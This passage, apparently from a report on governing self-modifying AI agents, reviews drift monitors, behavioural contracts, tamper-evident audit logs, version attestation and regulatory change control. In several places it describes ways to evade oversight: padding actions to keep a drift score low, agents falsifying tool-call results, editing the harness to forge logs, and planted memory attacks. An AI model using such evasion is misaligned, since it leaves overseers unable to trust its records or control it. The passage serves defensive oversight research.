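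The simulation ran for 300 steps with six tools, and three kinds of gradual drift began at step 50. The score passed 0.20 at step 130 in the scenario where delegation deepened, and at steps 256 and 258 in the two scenarios where tool use shifted. The enforcement signal never fired, and the design made that certain, because neither of the two forbidden tools was among the six available and delegation reached a depth of 5 against a limit of 10. The score also differed little between normal and alarming behaviour, rising in one scenario from 0.154 for the admission period to 0.217 at the end.

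Two further tests used existing software for running agents. In one, the score passed 0.30, a higher threshold, nine steps after the drift began. In the other, a script chose the tools instead of a language model, and the score took about 126 steps to pass 0.20, on average over six runs. Fernandez acknowledges that an agent could evade detection by keeping its score low while it drifts. The office agent could do this by reading three unnecessary files after every message.

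### A reference for an agent that has changed

Fernandez freezes the snapshot so that the standard cannot drift along with the agent. In the simulation, an ordinary anomaly detector compared the agent with the agent's own recent history, so its standard did drift. Its score rose to 0.388 and then fell to 0.270 as the new behaviour entered that history.

A frozen snapshot is useful only while behaviour at admission remains the right standard. Suppose the operator approves a rewrite in which the office agent queries a database instead of opening files one by one. If nothing else changes, 75 per cent of its actions now use a tool that isn't in the snapshot. D_t is 0.75, which adds 0.30 to the score, enough by itself to exceed the threshold of 0.20. The unwelcome shift towards messages added only 0.11 through the same term, so the approved change looks like the larger drift.

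If the operator keeps the old snapshot, the alarm stays on and may hide later changes. If the operator takes a new one from whatever the agent does next, unwelcome behaviour may become the standard. It is safer to treat the rewrite as a new admission, by running the new version on known tasks and checking what it does before taking a snapshot.

This may take too long for an agent that changes quickly. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 versions, and at 50 actions per snapshot, an agent with that many would need 4,000 supervised actions. Fifty actions is also a small sample, in which a tool used 5 per cent of the time will appear about two or three times. In the 300-step simulation, drift was detected between 80 and 208 steps after it began. If the office agent rewrote itself every 50 actions, drift that slow would continue through several versions before any alarm, and each new snapshot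 would include part of it.

### Contracts that tolerate some violations

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, another single-author preprint, starts from the view that an agent built on a language model will sometimes break rules. The contract therefore separates hard rules, which the agent must never break, from soft rules, which it may break briefly if it recovers. An agent satisfies the contract with parameters p, δ and k if two conditions hold over a session:

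- With probability at least p, the agent keeps every hard rule at every step.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules that the agent keeps falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

Suppose the office agent has ten soft rules about things like tone and length, with δ = 0.1 and k = 3. It may break any one of them permanently. If it breaks two, it has three steps to recover, but it may then immediately break two again, so it can spend three of every four steps below the standard and still satisfy the contract. That may be acceptable for tone but not for payments, so the spending limit has to be a hard rule.

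Bhardwaj uses a simple calculation to show the value of recovery. If an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99, independently of other steps, it completes 100 steps without a violation only 36.6 per cent of the time. If a recovery mechanism repairs 95 per cent of violations, the probability that no violation is left unrepaired over those 100 steps is at least 1 − 100 · 0.01 · 0.05 = 0.95. The preprint describes this as turning exponential decay into linear decay, but only the lower bound is linear. Under the same assumptions, the exact probability is 0.9995^100, or about 0.951, and it still decays exponentially, reaching 0.61 after 1,000 steps. The 36.6 per cent figure counts only runs without violations, while the 95 per cent figure also includes runs in which every violation was repaired.

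The preprint's main theorem is about drift. It models the drift D with the equation

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW.

Here α is the rate at which the agent's behaviour moves away from the contract, γ is the strength of the correction, and the last term is random noise. The correction grows with the drift, so on average the drift settles where the two forces balance, at

D* = α/γ.

If the office agent has a drift rate of 0.05 and a recovery rate of 0.20, its average drift settles at 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. If a rewrite of the planner then triples the drift rate to 0.15, the average rises toward 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. Starting from 0.25, the expected drift t steps after the rewrite is 0.75 − 0.50 · e^(−0.2t), which gives 0.57 after five steps and 0.68 after ten. To bring the average back to 0.25, the operator would have to triple the recovery rate to 0.60.

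The contract and the monitor are the same as before, and a report written before the rewrite would still give 0.25 as the bound. If the rewrite also made the agent less responsive to correction, lowering its recovery rate to 0.10, the formula would give 1.5. The preprint's drift score cannot exceed 1, so the model would no longer describe the agent.

### Whether the drift rates are stable

Bhardwaj tested these contracts in 1,980 sessions in which agents gave financial advice. No agent rewrote itself, but the sessions used several language models, and the differences between them suggest what replacing the model might do. Under one contract, average drift over 12 turns was 0.069 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.198 for Mistral Large 3. Corrective prompts always worked with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but only half the time with Llama and 17 per cent of the time with Mistral. A threefold change after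 a rewrite is therefore quite plausible, and an operator who changes the model has no reason to assume that the old rates still apply.

The rates may not be stable even for one version. GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then climbed to 0.169 by the twelfth. With constant rates, average drift changes fastest at the start and slows as it approaches its final level. A flat stretch followed by a climb suggests a rate changed during the session, perhaps because the conversation was getting longer. Bhardwaj takes the results to confirm the model, since drift never exceeded 0.27 and the fitted equation explained between 49 and 75 per cent of the variation. But if a score is still rising when the session ends, we can't tell where it will level off. Sessions without a contract had no drift score, so we also can't tell how much the contract reduced drift.

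In the main comparison, which covered 420 sessions and seven models, agents under contract broke soft rules an average of 6.15 times per session, compared with 0.10 for agents without one. Bhardwaj calls this a transparency effect, arguing that the contract reveals violations that would otherwise go unseen. But the same evaluator also checked the sessions without a contract against the same rules, and each model averaged between 0.00 and 0.30 violations. If those sessions had contained the hidden violations, the evaluator should have found them.

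Taken at face value, the results show that agents under contract broke more soft rules. The long list of rules in their instructions may have changed how they answered, or the evaluator may have treated the two groups differently, and the published figures don't show which. Average compliance with hard rules was slightly higher under contract, at 97.3 per cent against 96.1 per cent, though the difference was statistically significant for only two of the seven models. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, made these judgments, so it belongs in the trusted base.

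An operator can justify assuming that the rates are stable only by measuring them for the version in use, over sessions as long as the real ones, and measuring again after each rewrite. With a recovery rate of 0.20, the average takes about 15 steps to move 95 per cent of the way to a new level. If the agent changes its rates more often than that, the average never reaches the level the formula predicts.

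### What an audit after the event needs

Some breaches are discovered only when somebody complains. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent sends an e-mail that discloses too much, and the auditor's log shows a database query followed by a message. The log may omit that the agent first tried to send a different message, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved a revised version. Without those steps, the auditor can't distinguish an ordinary message from an attempt to get around the check. A trace that leaves out refused effects has the same weakness, so the auditor also needs the log of refusals.

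The paper asks for five kinds of evidence:

- The actions themselves, with enough detail to reconstruct them.
- The context, including retries, approvals and handovers between agents.
- Every field that the rule depends on.
- The chain of responsibility from the user to the tool that acted.
- A reason to trust the record, such as protection against later edits.

Nian and colleagues prove that if a field that the rule requires is missing from every relevant entry, nobody can tell from the record whether the agent complied, however many entries there are. If only one entry lacks the field, the record may still be enough. For example, if one of the office agent's payments has no amount but the others add up to 2,100 euros, the agent has exceeded its limit. If the others add up to 1,400 euros, the auditor can't tell whether it has.

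A missing log entry may mean that the agent never acted or that its action wasn't recorded. The paper suggests that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase might distinguish these cases, but leaves the question open.

For a self-modifying agent, the chain of responsibility should also identify the version that acted. Suppose the office agent wrote a payment tool on Tuesday and replaced it on Wednesday under the same name. If the log contains only the name, an auditor can't determine which code made Tuesday's payment. A fingerprint of the code in each entry would let the auditor identify it. Such records needn't slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues report tests in which checking each action in advance and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

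### Records made by the agent and records made around it

An agent's own account of its work is weak evidence. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) cites an investigation of the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts investigators reviewed, agents had altered what their tool calls returned. An account can also be wrong without intent to deceive. If the office agent reorganises its memory during a rewrite, the new version may describe Monday's payments incorrectly.

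Hua and colleagues therefore take their evidence from the harness. In their scheme, the company that provides an agent backs its promises with money:

1. The provider registers a promise, such as that the agent will e-mail only listed addresses, and deposits money in escrow on a public ledger that nobody can alter.
2. Software in the harness records each tool call, its result and any permission that a user gave. After every record, it sends the user a signed fingerprint of the log.
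3. A user who believes that the agent broke the promise files a claim and puts down a bond.
4. The provider has three days to hand over the log. An independent verifier compares it with the fingerprints and runs the check that the provider registered.
5. If the check finds a violation, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. Otherwise the provider receives the bond.

If the log is missing or doesn't match the fingerprints, the user wins, so a provider gains nothing by losing it.

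The researchers tested the checks on recorded runs from three benchmarks. The checks found at least one violation in 63.6 per cent of the runs that contained any. Many of the missed violations depended on information that existed only in conversation. For instance, a user might have typed "go ahead and pay him" without the harness recording an approval for a particular payment. When the researchers changed the harness to produce structured records of such information, detection rose to 79.8 per cent, which still left about a fifth of the violating runs undetected.

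False positives rose slightly, from 6.7 to 7.4 per cent, which matters if violations are rare. Suppose an operator checks 1,000 runs, of which 20 contain a violation. The checks would flag about 16 of those 20 and about 73 of the 980 compliant runs, so fewer than one alarm in five would be real. Under the insurance scheme, users choose which sessions to challenge, which should exclude many false alarms, but a provider might still have to pay for some compliant runs.

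Hua and colleagues assume that the agent cannot modify its harness, bypass the recording software or invent a user's approval. But many self-modifying agents can edit their harness. If the office agent replaced the code that records its tool calls, the fingerprints would not expose the false log, because they reveal only changes made after the recording. The recording software therefore has to run with the monitor, where the agent cannot change it.

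An auditor can sort the office agent's records by who makes them:

| Record | Who makes it | What a rewrite could do to later entries |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the day's work | The agent | Change or omit anything |
| Log of tool calls | The harness | Falsify them, if the agent may edit the harness |
| Trace of effects | The monitor | Nothing, while the monitor stays out of reach |
| Account statement | The bank | Nothing |

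Comparing records can reveal errors that no single record shows. If faulty software reports a 900-euro payment to the monitor as 90 euros, the bank statement will still show 900. But the bank has no record of the payments that the monitor refused or of what the agent was trying to buy.

### Checking old records against new rules

After a complaint, the company may want to check whether the agent followed a rule that nobody had thought of at the time, such as never e-mailing anyone the user hadn't mentioned. Somebody could reread every transcript, but would have to do so again for each new rule.

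*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tests a cheaper method. A language model that has not seen any of the rules reads each transcript once and writes a factual account of it, called a ledger. Later, a model reads the ledger with one rule and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The researchers tried this on 900 recorded runs from three benchmarks. They measured accuracy as the chance that a violating run scores higher than a compliant one, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5.

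On one benchmark's rules that combine several facts, a 12-billion-parameter model scored 0.777 from ledgers and 0.706 from full transcripts. A 31-billion-parameter model scored 0.713 from the transcripts. Most of the improvement from using ledgers came from the rule about emailing people the user hadn't mentioned. Checking eight rules with ledgers, including writing the ledgers, took about a fifth as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as rereading the transcripts. For a single rule, rereading took fewer tokens.

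The larger model did better with full transcripts than with ledgers on simple rules about single actions in the same benchmark, and on rules in another benchmark that required counting orders or adding up amounts. For the office agent's 2,000-euro limit, a program that adds up the payments gives an exact answer with less computation than a model. A score of 0.777 means that the model puts roughly two pairs in nine in the wrong order, which is good enough for choosing which runs to examine but not for deciding whether a provider owes somebody money.

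Nagarajan and colleagues found that ledgers failed on rules about the contents of messages, on long tool outputs, and when they didn't record who had taken each action. If the writer leaves the supplier's price out of its account of the client summary, nobody can find the disclosure from the ledger. The agent doesn't write the ledger, but the writer works from the transcript and will record as fact any tool result the agent has falsified. The company should therefore keep the full transcripts and any records made outside the agent, so that an auditor can check them when a ledger looks suspicious.

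## Which version of the agent the contract binds

Suppose the office agent breaks its contract on Tuesday with a payment tool it wrote that morning. The company approved only Monday's version, which broke no rule and no longer runs. A copy on a second computer may be running the same faulty tool, and a helper that took part in the breach may already have shut down.

As Ciliberto and colleagues note, the people or companies behind an agent may be liable for what it does. But a court's later decision about liability doesn't help a monitor that has to accept or refuse the new version's requests on Tuesday. The contract has to say what its permission covers:

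| | A named version | Whatever runs inside a boundary | The operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor checks | The agent's code and tools | The monitor and the walls around the agent | The result, and who ran the agent |
| After a rewrite | Permission lapses until somebody renews it | Permission continues | Liability continues |
| Copies and helpers | Exact copies match, altered ones don't | Covered while they stay inside | Covered if the operator answers for them |
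| Main weakness | Harmless edits end the permission, and some harmful changes don't | A copy that gets out escapes the contract | The remedy usually comes after the harm |

### Naming a version

An auditor can identify a version by its hash, the short fingerprint that L3M uses for approved files. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) defines the agent's identity as its program binary, the file that the computer runs. The agent supplies a cryptographic proof that this program produced a given output from given inputs, some of which can stay private. If the agent edits the program, it can no longer make a valid proof under the old identity.

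If an agent's identity is a hash of its files, correcting a spelling mistake in a comment creates a new identity, but a change outside those files does not. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, notes that an agent can acquire a new tool, such as a web browser, without altering its program binary. Zhou's certificates therefore name the model and include a hash of the full list of tools, which records each tool's version, code hash and permissions. When the agent requests access, the verifier hashes the current list and refuses if the result differs from the hash in the certificate. A person or organisation must then authorise the agent again.

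Under this scheme, the office agent would lose its access if it rewrote its payment tool, but not if it wrote itself a note that a supplier likes early payment. Zhou leaves memory out of the hash because it changes in ordinary use. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks in which a planted memory takes effect later with the authority of whichever session reads it. Hashing memory too would catch such an attack, but the agent would then lose its access after almost every conversation. For closed-source tools, Zhou's hash covers only the public description, so the tool's provider can change the code behind it without changing the hash.

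Two exact copies of an agent have the same hash. Zhou's certificates also contain a public key, which distinguishes the copies as long as each has its own private key. An agent can issue certificates to helpers, and every chain of certificates leads back to a person or organisation. A helper's limits can't be wider than its parent's (L3M restricts delegated authority in a similar way), but this rule checks each helper separately. If an agent may make ten requests a minute, the rule alone would let it create five helpers that may each make ten. A limit on the whole group still needs a shared monitor, like the one that enforces the 2,000-euro budget.

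### Proving which version is running

A hash identifies the version somebody registered, which may not be the one in use. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes recording the hash of an agent's weights on a blockchain. If somebody later alters the weights, the record still contains the original hash. The scheme never discloses the weights again after deployment, so an outsider can't recompute the hash and find the mismatch.

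Remote attestation uses hardware to measure what a distant computer has loaded. In a typical exchange:

1. The auditor sends the computer a fresh random number.
2. Protected hardware reports a hash of the software it measured when that software started.
3. The hardware signs the hash and the random number with a key that never leaves it.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the approved one.

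The random number prevents the computer from reusing an old answer. Anyone relying on the answer must also trust the hardware and its manufacturer. The measurement may miss software that loads afterward, and Zhou warns that an attested agent is still a threat if it silently gains tools.

Even a complete measurement establishes only which code is running. An auditor could attest the tool that pays the blocked account if a simulation finishes, and still not know whether it will ever pay. If the approved version contains a mistake, attestation confirms that this version is running but doesn't reveal the mistake.

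Many agents use a model that runs on another company's computers, so the auditor may have no hardware report. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) instead compares a coding agent's actions with samples from known models. It treats a match as evidence about the model's identity, not as attestation of its weights, and it allows the verdict "unknown". The comparison holds the harness fixed, so an auditor of a self-modifying agent would have to freeze the harness during the test. Otherwise, a new planner could look like a new model. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* also monitors behaviour, but its guarantee does not cover tampering that changes the behaviour by less than a set threshold.

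Zhou suggests replaying recorded requests and comparing the answers. If n independent checks find no difference, the share of requests on which the model differs from the declared one is at most 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. With α at 5 per cent, 100 checks that find no difference limit that share to about 3 per cent. If the agent then replaces its model, the auditor has to start the checks again.

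An auditor may also want to know that Tuesday's version descends from Monday's. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) derives an agent's weights from a cryptographic key and rechecks its identity at each transition to new weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine has no such protection, since its lineage is recorded only in an archive that the experimenters keep. A verified lineage would help an investigator trace a fault, but it wouldn't prevent faults. For example, the Hyperagents versions that skipped certificate checks were genuine descendants of the original.

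### Naming the boundary or the operator

Ciliberto and colleagues use attestation for the Airlock instead of the agent. Before signing the contract, both parties check that the approved build of the Airlock is running. The agent can then replace its planner every hour without a new attestation, because the contract covers every process that runs for the agent inside the Airlock. Attestation suits the Airlock better because, unlike the agent, it is meant to stay the same.

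A contract can bind the operator through every rewrite of the agent. Liability, or an insurance deposit of the kind Hua and colleagues propose, also gives the operator a reason to limit how often the agent changes. But several companies may be involved. If a model provider updates the weights and the office agent then rewrites its own harness, each company can blame the other's change for a bad payment. The contract should specify which company is responsible for each kind of change.

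A contract can combine these choices. The office agent's contract could enforce the 2,000-euro limit at the boundary, use hashes to identify which version made each payment, and make the company liable for the loss.

### Permission that lapses when something changes

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) links permission to version numbers for an agent that revises its plan during a long task. A person first approves a structured contract for the task. To add or replace a subgoal, the agent must submit evidence, called a witness, that the new plan stays within the contract. The witness records the current version numbers of the contract, the policy, the plan and the relevant facts about the world. Every protected effect needs a witness whose version numbers are all still current.

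The response depends on what has changed:

- **The plan:** if the change passes the check, the system installs the new plan and its witness in one step, and work continues.
- **The policy or a relevant fact:** the old witnesses lapse and execution stops. It resumes only after the system has checked the plan against the new versions.
- **The contract:** a person must approve the new contract, and a new execution begins.

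Suppose the office agent has permission to pay a supplier 600 euros, and the supplier's bank details then change. If the contract treats those details as relevant, the system stops the payment even though it is within the budget. The system first reserves an effect and then commits it, and if the version changes between the two steps, it cancels the reservation. Zhu and Wang prove that the agent stays within its contract if, among other conditions, every protected effect goes through this mechanism and no payment can occur between a change and the cancellation.

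They tested the mechanism on 48 pairs of cases, each with one case that stayed within the task and one that drifted outside it. The full system completed all 48 legitimate cases and stopped all 48 drifted ones, denying 43 and requiring reauthorisation for five. No drifted case reached a forbidden state, compared with 33 under a plain list of permitted actions. A stronger comparison system, which checked the whole planned sequence against the agent's history, also kept every case out of a forbidden state but let 11 drifted cases finish, including all five that relied on outdated permission.

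Only those five cases tested the version check directly. Zhu and Wang wrote them themselves and fixed the expected outcomes in advance, and the runs needed no live language model. The results are good evidence that the software follows its specification, but they don't show how often a real agent would drift or how often reauthorisation would interrupt it. The check is quick, taking a median of 84 microseconds for a change of plan on one laptop-class processor.

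The version numbers do not cover the agent's code, weights or memory. If the office agent replaced its planner, execution would continue, and the new planner would have to supply valid witnesses, as the old one did. An operator could add a hash of the agent to the version numbers, so that every rewrite suspended execution. But the recheck examines the plan, so an unchanged plan would pass whichever planner had proposed it. The suspension would be useful only if somebody examined the new version of the agent.

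### The uncertified window

That examination may be slow. Under the scheme in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), a change to an agent or its working environment can invalidate its certificate, and the developer must then repeat the whole application with an updated agent and new evidence. Gumbau Mezquita's "uncertified window" is the time when a new version is already acting but the verifier hasn't reached a verdict. The window opens whenever an agent acts before a check finishes, so it doesn't depend on the persistence theorem.

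Suppose certification takes six hours and the office agent rewrites itself after every two hours of work. If it waits for each certificate, it works two hours out of every eight. In general, an agent that works for w hours between rewrites and waits c hours for each certificate is active w/(w + c) of the time.

If the agent doesn't wait, the first version starts at midnight and its certificate arrives at six in the morning, four hours after the second version replaced it. An auditor who checks one version at a time falls two versions further behind every six hours. Three auditors working in parallel could keep up, but each certificate would still arrive four hours after its version was replaced. Late certificates have some value, because the company can use them to decide which past payments to re-examine.

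The operator can often avoid both idle time and uncertified code by keeping the certified version running while the auditor examines its successor. The agent then gets a new version at most once every six hours. The operator must be able to control when a rewrite takes effect, and this approach is a poor choice if the rewrite fixes a dangerous fault in the running version.

The new version could also run at once with less authority, such as a spending limit of 100 euros until its certificate arrives. All uncertified versions would have to share that limit, just as all versions share the 2,000-euro budget. The monitor's own rule applies even before a version is certified, because the monitor checks each payment before it happens.

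*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes certificates that weaken with age. An agent certified with a robustness score R has an effective score of R · e^(−λt) after time t, where λ sets the rate of decay. Random audits become more likely the longer the agent has gone without one. The score falls fastest at the beginning, although the paper claims that the decay starts slowly and accelerates. The decay also depends only on time, so rewrites don't lower the score. With a starting score of 0.9, a decay rate of 0.1 an hour and a minimum of 0.5 for making payments, the office agent could keep making payments for almost six hours, through two rewrites. Reducing the score at every rewrite would suit a self-modifying agent better.

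Certificates can also fail to protect an operator even when the agent hasn't changed. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) shows that a certificate's statistical guarantee can still hold while an adversary exploits the system after certification. Its remedy is to keep monitoring the system after certification and revoke permission when needed. This reduced verified violations in tests with live agents.

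### Changes approved in advance

If the auditor can approve a change in advance, the agent can make it without delay. The EU's AI Act permits advance approval for high-risk systems, which must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. The high-risk category includes software for ranking job applicants but probably not an agent that pays invoices.

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change after the system reaches the market that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The 2024 wording of Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any substantial modification, even if the current user keeps using the system. For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

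These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act. The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) reports that the high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

Suppose an agent ranks job applicants, and its provider plans to adjust the ranking each month within stated limits and test every adjustment for bias. If the initial assessment covers that plan, the monthly changes need no new assessment. But if the agent writes itself a tool that searches applicants' social media, the plan doesn't cover it, and somebody must decide whether the tool affects compliance, which can be as hard as the original audit. Recital 128, which explains the rule, sets a lower threshold by referring to changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a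 change of software architecture. It describes the exempt kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits an adjusted ranking much better than a new tool.

Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks and benefits. It can then make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. The agency published final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The plans work well for retraining software that reads medical scans on more images, because the manufacturer knows beforehand what will change and how to test it.

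Some self-modifying agents could fit it too. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* confines changes to a small adapter and a versioned harness around a frozen model, and its gates can select only among behaviours that the model already produces. The harness of Tayebati and colleagues lets the agent revise only its operating rules. But a narrow kind of edit can have wide effects. If a list of planned changes includes "the agent may add a rule in ordinary language", that entry covers both "check the invoice number" and "pay every invoice on arrival".

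Open-ended self-modification, in which the agent invents changes that nobody has thought of, does not fit a list of foreseen changes. A provider might try to cover every change by listing "any rewrite that passes our tests", but this specifies only the tests in advance, so it is hard to reconcile with rules based on what the provider has foreseen. It would also leave the assessor relying entirely on the tests.

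A regulator could certify the process instead. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) proposes this under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products. The certificate would state that a product is continuously tested and repaired, rather than that it was secure on a given date. For the office agent, a similar certificate could state that every new version passes a fixed gate and that every payment goes through a fixed monitor. The agent could then change in ways nobody had listed, but any change to the gate or the monitor would require a new certificate.
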